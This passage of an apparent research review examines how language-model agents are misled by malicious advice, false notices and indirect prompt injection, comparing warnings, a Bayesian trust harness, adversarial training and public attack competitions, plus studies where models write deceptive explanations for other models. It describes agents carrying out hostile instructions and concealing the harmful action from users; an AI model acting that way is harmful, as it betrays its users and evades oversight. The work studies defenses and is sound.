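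The results for individual tasks support the same conclusion. The warning recovered 25.0 points in Web Navigation and 28.3 in Online Commerce, but lowered scores by 20.8 and 20.0 points when the advice was good. In Code Merging, it recovered only 0.8 points and lowered scores by 5.8. A model convinced by the malicious advisor's technical objections in that task will also judge the advice to be correct, and the warning permits it to follow advice it judges correct. The warning could only help a model that had accepted the advice without assessing it, or that already doubted it.

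The warning's effect also varied by model. Qwen3.8-27B gained 35.0 points against malicious advice but lost 31.7 with benevolent advice, so the warning almost entirely just made it distrust advice, good or bad. DeepSeek V4 Flash did better on balance, gaining 28.3 points and losing 11.7. Grok 4.5 did slightly worse against malicious advice when warned, and also lost 13.3 points with benevolent advice. With 24 tasks, some of these differences will be due to chance.

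### How the vigilance harness works

The researchers' second remedy, the vigilance harness, uses a program instead of the model to decide whom to trust. The harness asks the acting model three separate questions. For the first, the model reads the advisor's message and identifies the single action it recommends. For the second, the model rates that action without being shown the message again, so the advisor's arguments can't sway the rating. For the third, the model gives the action it would take without any advice. The program then uses the rating to update its trust in the advisor, and compares this trust with the model's self-confidence, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

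Robinson and colleagues describe the update as Bayesian, meaning that it revises an earlier degree of belief in the light of new evidence. A simple rule of this kind takes four equations, though the researchers' own formula may differ in detail. Let u be the current trust in the advisor, v the rating, α the step size and τ the self-confidence. The program first turns the rating into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for how likely a well-meaning advisor would be to make this suggestion:

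q = (1 + v)/2

It then applies Bayes' rule to find how likely it is that the advisor means well:

b = uq / (uq + (1 − u)(1 − q))

Trust moves part of the way towards this value, and moves less if the rating was lukewarm:

u′ = u + α|v|(b − u)

Finally, the program chooses the action:

action = the advised one if u′ ≥ τ, otherwise the model's own choice

Suppose trust is 0.5, the step size is 0.5, and the model rates a suggestion −0.6. Then q and b are both 0.2, and the new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41. If the model solves 70% of such tasks alone, its self-confidence is 0.7. Trust is lower than that, so the program ignores the advice.

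If the model is completely certain, a rating of −1 makes b equal to 0 and moves trust from 0.5 to 0.25, and a rating of 1 makes b equal to 1 and moves trust from 0.5 to 0.75. One suggestion can't move trust outside that range. In Online Commerce and Code Merging, the acting model makes only one decision per task. If trust resets to 0.5 with each task, a harness with a self-confidence of 0.2 will always follow the advice and one with a self-confidence of 0.8 never will, whatever the ratings are.

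The paper reports results for several fixed levels of self-confidence, and they fit this prediction closely:

| Self-confidence | Code Merging, malicious | Code Merging, benevolent | Online Commerce, malicious | Online Commerce, benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 100% | 58.3% | 93.3% |
| Measured for the model | 63.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| 0.8 | 66.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
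| No advisor at all | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.8% | 67.8% |

At 0.2, the models always succeed with good advice and never with bad advice, as they would if they always followed it. At 0.8, their results are almost the same with good advice, bad advice or no advisor. The harness then protects the models completely from bad advice, but only because they ignore all advice.

The measured level, which the main experiment used, is close to this second extreme. Most models solve between 60% and 80% of these tasks alone, and trust can't exceed 0.75 after one suggestion. If the harness had set self-confidence to each model's baseline in each task, Grok 4.5 in Code Merging (76.7%) and Qwen3.8-27B in Online Commerce (80%) could never have followed any advice, however highly they rated it.

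### How much of the protection comes from not listening

With the measured level, the harness recovered 36.4 points under malicious advice, about twice as much as the warning, but it lowered performance by 17.2 points under benevolent advice. Good advice normally lifts the models about 20 points above their baseline, and with the harness only about 3 of those points are left. Robinson and colleagues' description of the harness as largely retaining the benefits of good advice is therefore too favorable. In Web Navigation, models with the harness and a benevolent advisor did worse than models working alone (66.7% against 79.2%).

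It helps to compare both remedies with a policy of ignoring all advice, which costs nothing to set up:

| Policy | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| Ignoring all advice | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The best policy depends on how much of the advice is malicious. On these averages, an unwarned model does better than one that ignores all advice as long as less than about a third of the advice is malicious. The warning helps only when more than 46% is malicious, and at that point ignoring all advice works even better. So the warning is never the best of the four policies. The harness is best only when between 32% and 39% of the advice is malicious, and then by less than half a point.

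This calculation treats every failure as equally harmful, which is often wrong. A virus that wipes a computer does more harm than a missed demo. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding viruses might accept either remedy when a much smaller share of the advice is bad. They would also have an even stronger reason to tell the model to ignore all advice.

But the harness can do more than block advice. At a self-confidence of 0.5, it follows suggestions the model rates above zero and rejects those rated below zero. In the two tasks with one decision, this setting averages 76.7% when half the advice is bad, compared with 67.2% for ignoring all advice and 71.3% for the measured level of self-confidence. Here the models show vigilance in the full sense, because they use good advice and reject much of the bad. The ratings evidently contain useful information that the main setting mostly discards.

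The same setting did badly in Web Navigation. Models with a benevolent advisor solved only 33.3% of the tasks, and only 20.8% with a self-confidence of 0.2, although following this advisor at every step would lead to the demo. The scores were probably low because the models rated even good suggestions close to zero. Each task takes several decisions, so a run of poor ratings can push a model's trust in an honest advisor below almost any threshold. Robinson and colleagues recommend the measured level because it did better than 0.5 when averaged over all three tasks. But to use it, a developer has to know how often the model succeeds at the task alone, and they will seldom know this for an agent that does many kinds of work.

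The repeated Sokoban experiment in the October version also shows that the harness depends on the models' ratings. Sokoban was the only environment where the warning protected models from malicious advice better than the harness did. The models rated bad moves less negatively there, which gave the harness a weaker signal. The harness also makes the models produce more text per action than the warning does, so it costs more to run.

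### Drawing attention to a speaker's motives

A warning can also name a reason for doubt, such as a salesman's commission. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take such reasons into account. In the first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue than yellow dots an image contained. One player then learned the other's estimate and whether it was deliberate advice or an answer seen in secret. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their own estimates further towards an answer seen in secret than towards one given as advice. Both models also shifted further when the players shared their rewards than when they competed.

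The models became easier to influence when they reasoned in writing before answering, so written reasoning does not reliably make a model vigilant. In three of four conditions, their estimates moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people's estimates moved a little over a third of the way.

For the second experiment, Wu and colleagues needed a standard for how much trust a motivated speaker deserves. They took a rational model from psychology, which assumes that a speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward and her own:

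R_joint = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

Here R_L is what the listener gains from an action, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (completely selfish) to 1 (completely altruistic). The speaker is more likely to make statements that would raise this joint reward more if the listener took them at face value. A vigilant listener works backwards from the speaker's statement to infer what the product is probably worth.

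Suppose a product would cost the listener 5 units of well-being and earn the speaker 10. With λ = 0.9, the joint reward is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 10 = −3.5, so a benevolent speaker wouldn't recommend it. With λ = 0.2, the joint reward is 7, so a selfish speaker would. A listener can therefore infer that a product is probably good if the benevolent speaker recommends it, but can infer much less from the selfish speaker's recommendation.

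The researchers described recommendations about finance, property and medicine from speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and what they stood to gain. In these short scenarios, the judgments of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the rational model. Three small models did worse, at 0.29 to 0.61. Three models trained to reason at length before answering also did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek R1. When DeepSeek R1 had to help a user judge a recommendation instead of judging it for itself, its correlation fell from 0.79 to −0.14.

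The models did much worse on real advertisements. The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the names of brands and products removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the quality of each product, how trustworthy the channel was and how much the channel benefited from the deal. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, every correlation with the rational model was below 0.2, and the average was about 0.06.

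Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's "intentions and incentives". All twelve correlations rose, eight of them significantly, but the average was still only about 0.18 and the highest 0.31, far below the results for the short scenarios. Longer advertisements also produced weaker agreement than shorter ones, so models may overlook a speaker's motives when a message contains a lot of other material.

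Even this modest improvement is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues gave the rational model each language model's own ratings of trust and incentives, so the correlation measures whether the language model's judgments are consistent with each other. A language model that wrongly trusted every channel could still score well. The added sentence also names the rational model's two inputs, so it may have brought the answers closer to the rational model's without making them more accurate about the products. Because every message was a paid advertisement, we can't tell from the experiment whether the sentence would make language models distrust honest recommendations.

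Some misleading text comes from people with no bad motive, such as a user who sincerely believes something false. Robinson and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2026) on how a lack of epistemic vigilance can lead models to leave harmful beliefs unchallenged. Telling a model to look for incentives to deceive would help little with such a user.

### Warnings against false documents and notices

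In another group of experiments, the misleading text is a document and the model has to answer a question or carry out a request. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave six models a multiple-choice question together with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They measured how often each model switched to that answer on questions it had answered correctly without the passage. Their warning told the model to rely on its own knowledge if the document appeared to contain incorrect information.

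On one set of general-knowledge questions, the warning lowered this rate much more for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini. Han and colleagues report drops of 69.1 and 20.1 percentage points, although their chart's caption calls such figures percentage changes. The warning made little difference to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These models also knew fewer of the answers to begin with than the two GPT models did, so the weaker models again benefited least. Han and colleagues suggest that the smaller models follow general instructions less strictly. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation because each model had already answered the questions correctly, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

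Even the warned version of the prompt began with an instruction to answer on the basis of the document, so a model that adopted the false answer may have been following that instruction. Because all the documents argued for wrong answers, the experiment can't show whether warned models would also reject accurate documents that corrected their mistakes.

A warning that states the truth does not always work better than a general one. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered models' internal states so that the models misread what the user had asked about. The models dropped the false topic and wrote only about the true one in 3–4% of cases after any warning, and a warning that named the true topic did no better than a vague one. The researchers did not persuade the models of anything, so the result is weak evidence about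 advice given in text. It does suggest that a warning depends on the model still being able to read it correctly. In one case, a model misread the word "cellphone" in the warning as "quark".

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test of a warning against false text. They wrote 196 false notices, for example about payments, passwords or changed schedules, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organization. A model first rated how credible a notice was, and then a user asked the model to use simulated tools to do what the notice required. The table shows the share of notices the models acted on and, for false notices, compares the warning with an unrelated text of the same length.

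| Model | False notices, unrelated text | False notices, warning | Genuine notices, no warning | Genuine notices, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 73% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning reduced harmful actions significantly in every model except Qwen3-14B. Gemma-2-27B had the best trade-off, acting on 21 fewer false notices in a hundred and only 7 fewer genuine ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, which resisted best without the warning, it prevented 22 harmful actions in a hundred but also 41 legitimate ones. The same model also lost more than it gained from the warning in the October experiments of Robinson and colleagues, by 10.0 points against 6.7. A warning may do little to help a model that already resists deception well.

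Kanaan and colleagues also tried longer warnings that included examples of misleading messages and explained what was wrong with them, but none protected any of the models better than the simple warning. All the warnings made the models' credibility ratings better at separating false notices from genuine ones. This was true even of Qwen3-14B, which still acted on nearly all the false ones, apparently because its judgment had little influence on what it did.

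The ratings in *Under the Influence* left open whether models trust others too much or merely fail to scrutinize what they read. This experiment also provides evidence for the second explanation. When the researchers removed the rating question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, so asking a model to assess a message makes it more careful. But the models still acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy.

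The models had just said they didn't believe the notices, so trust can't explain why they acted on them either. Many seem to have acted because the user told them to. In a further test, the user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, without requesting the action. The models then acted on 27% of the false notices they distrusted, compared with 67% after a direct request. They also carried out fewer legitimate actions, so the change made them less active in general. Some of the false notices also concerned schedules or locations that the model couldn't check. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every request for passwords or payments but acted on 48% of these more ordinary notices.

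If the problem lies in disposition, training should be able to change it more deeply than a sentence in the prompt can. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, then tested them on 204 attacks adapted from fact-checking archives and scam text messages. When the prompt included a rating question about whether the model believed the message, training reduced harmful actions from 78% to 27% in Llama and from 87% to 16% in Gemma. Llama still carried out 97% of genuine requests, but Gemma's share fell to 84%. Without the rating question, the trained Llama acted on 71% of the attacks and the trained Gemma on 44%, so the models depended on that question for much of what they had learned.

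## Do more capable models resist being misled better?

Robinson and colleagues compared five or six models at a time, which is too few to tell whether capable models usually resist deception better than weak ones. Other researchers have compared as many as 22, and their results depend on how they tried to mislead the models. Larger models resist false hints in exam questions better, but when agents encounter hostile or faulty text during a task, capability predicts resistance only weakly. Most of these researchers measured capability by a score on a separate exam rather than by how often each model succeeded alone at the same task.

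### False hints in exam questions

*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. The two Llama models, for example, had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. All eight models took nine multiple-choice tests, on subjects from common sense to graduate-level science, and then retook them with a line after each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

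The models started with different accuracies, so the researchers divided each model's drop in accuracy by its original accuracy. A fall from 80% to 75% is then a loss of 6.25%, and a fall from 60% to 55% is a loss of 8.33%. Every model did worse with false hints, but in all four families the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy on average. With only four families, though, all four pairs would point the same way one time in eight even if size made no difference.

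A model could also resist misleading hints by ignoring all hints. To rule that out, Samsami and colleagues gave the models true hints, and all the models scored close to 100%. The larger models therefore used good hints and rejected more of the bad ones, and vigilance in the full sense requires both. Larger models also generally complied more often when told to give a wrong answer on purpose, except in the Gemma family.

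Larger models might resist false hints merely because they saw the test questions in training and memorized the answers. To check for memorization, the researchers deleted the questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and left only the four options. Seven of the eight models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. But a ninth model, whose training data was guaranteed not to contain MMLU, also scored above 25%. As the researchers deleted more of each question, its accuracy fell much like that of a model they had deliberately trained on the test. Models can evidently work out many answers from the options alone, so a good score without the question doesn't prove memorization. However, this comparison did not involve false hints, and the researchers concede that memorization may contribute to resistance.

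Part of the larger models' advantage could also come from guessing less. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer, and otherwise follows the hint instead of guessing. If it knows 20% of the answers, it will guess another 20% correctly without hints and score 40%. False hints take away the lucky guesses, so its score falls to 20%, a relative loss of 50%. A model that behaves the same way but knows 80% of the answers falls from 85% to 80%, a relative loss of about 6%. The first model seems about eight times as susceptible, although both treat hints identically.

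An example from Samsami and colleagues fits this account. Both Llama models had to shift the binary digits of 1 three places to the left, which gives 8, but the hint gave the answer as 3. The larger model worked out 8 and corrected the hint. The smaller one mistakenly got 4, which was not among the options, and then accepted the hint. The researchers present this as a case where both models had the knowledge they needed, but the smaller one had no usable answer of its own to give instead of 3.

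Kanaan and colleagues' false notices also misled Gemma-2-27B less often than the smaller Gemma-2-9B. But they misled Qwen3-14B more often than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so size is a poorer guide to resistance when the models come from different developers.

### Two public competitions

AI agents read emails, web pages and files that strangers may have written. In a prompt injection attack, someone uses such material to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on a public test of attacks on AI agents. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly. Attacks through material the agent read succeeded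 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat.

The organizers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models and compared the results with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be less vulnerable, but the organizers describe the correlation as limited and give no coefficient. They point out that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and that GPT-4.5 is far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. The difference between o3-mini and o4-mini may be partly because o4-mini was not in the competition and nobody had designed an attack for it.

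*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, tended to be less vulnerable, with a correlation of −0.31 between score and attack success rate (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29.

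Within the Claude family, robustness rose with capability. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. The more capable of Amazon's two models was also less vulnerable. Differences between developers were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

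Much of the trend within the Claude family may also come from the second condition for success, concealment. When Haiku took the harmful action, its reply met this condition about 42% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet and 24% for Opus. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that Haiku took the harmful action in roughly 3.1% of attempts, Sonnet in 2.7% and Opus in 2.1%. On that estimate, Opus, the most capable model, was still the hardest to mislead, but by less than the success rates suggest, because much of its advantage came from replies that revealed the attack.

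The comparison with GPQA Diamond has another weakness. The organizers switched off reasoning for most of the models, to be fair to those that lack it, but took most of the GPQA Diamond scores from published figures. If a model earned its published score with reasoning switched on, that score overstates the model's capability in the competition.

### Hostile text in long tasks

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of 56 attack scenarios across 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, rather than human attackers who adapted to each model.

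The study tested 19 models without any defence and collected 26,220 attacked runs. GPT-4o mini read the record of each run and judged whether the hostile text had influenced the agent's actions. By this measure, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models.

The correlation between this rate and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was −0.28. The chart showing this correlation includes only 16 of the 19 models, which gives a confidence interval from about −0.68 to 0.25. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are among the three missing models. Attacks succeeded more often than average against GPT-5 (26.3%) and less often against GPT-5.4 (12.6%), so it is hard to guess how including them would change the correlation.

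The judge's errors may also have weakened the correlation, since random errors in either measure move a correlation towards zero. Nguyen and colleagues had people label a sample of runs weighted towards difficult cases. The judge, GPT-4o mini, missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied with the attack. Some rates are unreliable for other reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but the researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

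GPT-5 shows that a model can perform tasks well and still be susceptible to deception. It completed 92.5% of the tasks without an attack, which no other model exceeded, and 94.3% when attacked. But it often treated the hostile instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. Measuring susceptibility by the fall in task performance would therefore have made GPT-5 appear immune. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano followed the hostile instructions in only 8.4% of runs.

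Larger models within a family did not always do better either. The larger Llama and Gemma models resisted more often than the smaller ones, but the smallest Qwen model resisted best in its family. That model is also from a newer generation, so its training may have mattered more than its size.

### Faulty information without an attacker

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten recent models on information that was faulty but not hostile. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or replaced something true with something false. The models worked on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which requires using many software tools. Only one of these three types of alteration involved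 false information, so the results are less direct evidence about deception than those of the competitions.

The researchers measured each model's relative degradation:

D = 100 × (C − P) / C

Here C is the model's score on the original tasks and P is its score on the altered ones. On Toolathlon, GPT-5.6 Sol fell 4.3 points, from 34.0 to 29.7, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fell 4.9 points, from 12.0 to 7.1. These drops were 12.6% and 40.8% of their original scores. Comparing only the points lost would have made the two models look about equally robust, because a model with a low original score has few points to lose.

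Dividing by a low score also magnifies the effect of chance. Qwen3.8-Max's score of 12 means it solved three of the 25 tasks. With the same score on the altered tasks, its relative degradation would have been 11% if it had solved two, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 56% if it had solved four.

All ten models did worse on both sets of altered tasks, with an average relative drop in performance of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The three most capable models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, lost less than half as much as the others on average. Across all ten models, they report a weak positive association between capability and robustness, which was not significant on either set of tasks. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is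 about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon.

Models of similar capability could still differ greatly in how well they resisted being misled. DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash are one point apart on the index, but on APEX-Agents V4 Pro lost 4.4% of its score and V4 Flash lost 46.6%. V4 Flash had the highest original score of all ten models and the largest relative loss.

Models' robustness on one set of tasks was also almost uncorrelated with their robustness on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.05. If robustness varies this much from task to task, no general measure of capability can predict it well.

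### How weak is the link?

The correlations look more consistent when they share a direction. In this table, a positive value means that more capable models resisted better:

| Test | Models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later competition | 13 | 0.31 | −0.29 to 0.74 |
| Hostile text in long tasks | 16 | 0.28 | −0.25 to 0.68 |
| Faulty information, APEX-Agents | 10 | 0.30 | −0.41 to 0.78 |
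| Faulty information, Toolathlon | 10 | 0.36 | −0.35 to 0.81 |

All four estimates are close to 0.3, although every interval includes zero. Robinson and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.28, across 18 pairs of models and tasks. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of a significant result. These comparisons are much smaller, so their lack of significance is only weak evidence against a modest link.

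Pooling the average of the two AgentPerturb figures with the other two figures, weighted by the number of models, gives a correlation of 0.30, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.58. This interval is probably too narrow, because the comparisons share developers and even some models. Still, a modest tendency for more capable models to resist being misled better is more plausible than no relation.

Such a tendency would help little in judging a particular model. If the correlation were 0.3 and scores followed a bell curve, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would also be the more resistant one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the two traits were unrelated.

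### Why exams and agent tasks give different results

A false hint about an exam question often contradicts something the model learned in training, and larger models have learned more. But agents also have to deal with claims that their training may not contradict, such as claims about an unfamiliar website, a particular company's procedures or the price of a certain used car. A capable agent could check such a claim elsewhere, but only if it recognizes that the claim might be false. Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed an altered version of a task it had solved in its original form. In 27 of these runs, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it did not suggest in any of the 30 that someone had altered its information. Most often, it accepted a false value and carried it through to the final result.

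Following a hostile instruction is also a different failure from believing false advice. An instruction to change a file makes no claim that the model could check against its knowledge, so the model has to recognize that the instruction comes from someone with no right to give it. Being good at following instructions may even make a model more vulnerable. Samsami and colleagues credited the larger models for giving wrong answers when told to, but an agent that also obeys instructions in every file it reads is easy to exploit. The competitions and Nguyen and colleagues' experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether capable models recognize false advice.

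Developers can train a model to resist hostile instructions without making it more capable. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Meta-SecAlign* with two Llama models, among others. Each training example paired a user's request with material that contained an unrelated instruction. They had the model answer the request and the instruction separately before this training, then trained it to favor the answer to the user's request over the other.

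| Llama-3.3-70B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.7% | 67.6% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded (InjecAgent) | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 14.7% | 1.9% |

Chen and colleagues almost eliminated the model's susceptibility to these attacks, while its exam scores hardly changed. This intervention is stronger evidence than a weak correlation across models that susceptibility can change without much change in capability. It also helps to explain why developers differ so much, since two companies with equally capable models may have put very different amounts of effort into this kind of training.

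Nguyen and colleagues tested the same two Llama sizes in their own environment. Without the training, attacks succeeded in 29.6% of runs against the 70-billion-parameter model and 25.8% against the 8-billion-parameter model. The intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that the stronger model was more vulnerable, but there is also no sign that being almost nine times as large helped. The training lowered the rates to 7.8% for the larger model and 11.5% for the smaller one.

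A model with a low attack success rate can also be bad at ordinary tasks. One variant of the training left Llama-3.3-70B with an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, but cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 59.8% to 15.5%. It had learned to ignore the user's own request too. After Chen and colleagues corrected this, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks. Even then, it had learned only to disregard instructions in material marked as untrusted, which would not help it judge advice from a colleague it is supposed to listen to.

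Weak agents may also appear resistant because they can't carry out the attack. Besides the judge's verdicts, Nguyen and colleagues report automatic checks for concrete results, such as a changed file. According to the judge, Llama-3.2-3B followed hostile text in 29.9% of runs, but the checks found a completed attack in only 16.2%. For GPT-5, the two figures were 26.3% and 25.8%, so it seems to have completed nearly every attack it began.

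The same pattern appears across the 18 models that also ran the tasks without an attack. Their task performance, measured by test scripts, has a correlation of only 0.03 with the attack success rate as scored by the judge, but 0.53 (interval 0.09 to 0.80) with the rate as scored by the automatic checks. By the automatic checks, then, agents that were better at their own tasks tended to complete more of the attackers' tasks. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this correlation falls to 0.44 and is no longer significant. The automatic checks also sometimes count a file that the agent would have written anyway, and more active agents may trigger more of these false alarms. Still, weak models can look safer than they are when an attack counts as successful only if the agent finishes it.

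### What extra reasoning buys

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can often choose how much of it they do. In the 2025 competition's benchmark, reasoning showed little clear benefit for robustness, though it might be expected to give a model more opportunity to detect that something is wrong. Switching it on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was not clearly more robust than Gemini models that do not.

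Dziemian and colleagues found a larger benefit in Kimi K2. They ran 2,449 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model in the competition, and these succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. This comparison may understate how much reasoning helped, because the collection included attacks that had already worked against the version with reasoning and none developed against the version without reasoning. But this result covers only one model, and they ran each attack only once, though the same attack can produce different results on the same model.

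Reasoning protects a model only if it leads the model to examine the misleading text. In Samsami and colleagues' example, the larger Llama model rejected a false hint because it worked out the answer for itself. Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash at its maximum reasoning effort, but in the 30 failures they examined, the model almost never questioned its information. In Wu and colleagues' estimation game, models became easier to influence when they wrote out their reasoning, perhaps because they used it to justify the other player's answer.

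Dealing with bad information can also take more tokens. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average to solve altered tasks than original ones. The median hardly changed, so the increase came from a few very long runs. Xu and colleagues altered some tasks by giving the model a false description of a tool that otherwise worked normally. This lowered its success rate about four times as much as adding a fake tool or removing a real one. When a tool is missing, the model gets an error it can reason about, but it gets no sign that a description is false.

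## Are models that persuade well also hard to persuade?

If models use the same faculty to persuade others and to judge arguments, as Mercier and Sperber's theory implies, the most persuasive models should also be the hardest to mislead. Researchers have tested this by having models take turns persuading one another and being persuaded. In one game, models that were good at deceiving also tended to be good at detecting deception. In a negotiation game the correlation was weak, and two other studies found that the better persuaders were easier to persuade. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers measured persuasion and from models that refused to mislead.

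### Misleading explanations of exam answers

Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, tested four older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They took questions from four subjects in MMLU, paired each with a right or a wrong answer, and asked a model whether the answer was correct. Another model, the deceiver, then wrote an explanation arguing for the opposite of the truth, and the first model read it and judged the answer again. The deception rate is the share of correct judgments that the explanations overturned.

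Every model deceived every other model, and itself, much of the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, below the 50% that guessing would have scored. The weaker a model was, the more often the explanations fooled it. The researchers estimate this correlation at −0.62, but report it as r < −0.45 because a test at the 5% level ruled out anything weaker than −0.45. The test probably overstates the certainty of this limit, because it treats the results for the four deceivers as independent even though the same four models were the targets each time.

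Without any explanation, the smallest model, Llama-2 7B, accepted 77% of the right answers and 76% of the wrong ones, so it was guessing. A bare statement that the answer was right or wrong misled it more often than any model's explanation did. Such statements misled GPT-3.5 much less often than real explanations did. As with the false hints in exam questions, part of the correlation may therefore arise because weak models have no answer of their own.

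For deceivers the correlation was −0.87, so more capable models tended to fool others less. GPT-3.5 was both the hardest model to fool and the worst at fooling others. Heitkoetter and colleagues suspected that it did badly as a deceiver because it refused more often, so its results may not reflect a trade-off between the two abilities. When a model refuses, the target gets no misleading argument and usually keeps its correct answer, and the attempt counts as a failed deception.

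To check, they labelled 480 explanations by hand and removed those in which the model refused to defend the false claim. They kept nonsensical explanations that argued only for the false claim. GPT-3.5 had refused 15.8% of the time and the Llama models between 4.2% and 5.5%. Without the refusals, the correlation weakened to −0.46, with a stated uncertainty of 0.26.

Refusals alone can make the correlation between capability and deception strongly negative, even if all the models are equally persuasive. Suppose all four models succeed 80% of the time when they try to deceive, and never when they refuse. A Llama model that refuses 5% of the time will then have a deception rate of 76%, while GPT-3.5, which is the most capable of the four and refuses more often, will have a rate of 67%. Refusals may not explain the whole change in the correlation, however, because the cleaned sample was small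 and random error may also have weakened it.

### A claimed trade-off

Roy's (2025) master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, reports an inverse relation among nine newer open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. Each model played characters, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher living in Germany, and wrote a paragraph in character for or against a tweet about the war in Ukraine. The tweets came from a dataset for studying propaganda. Another model, also in character, answered five questions about whether it believed the tweet, before and after reading the paragraph.

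Roy measured the change in belief with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P stands for the answers before and Q for the answers after, both scaled to sum to 1, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P_i ln(P_i/M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i ln(Q_i/M_i)

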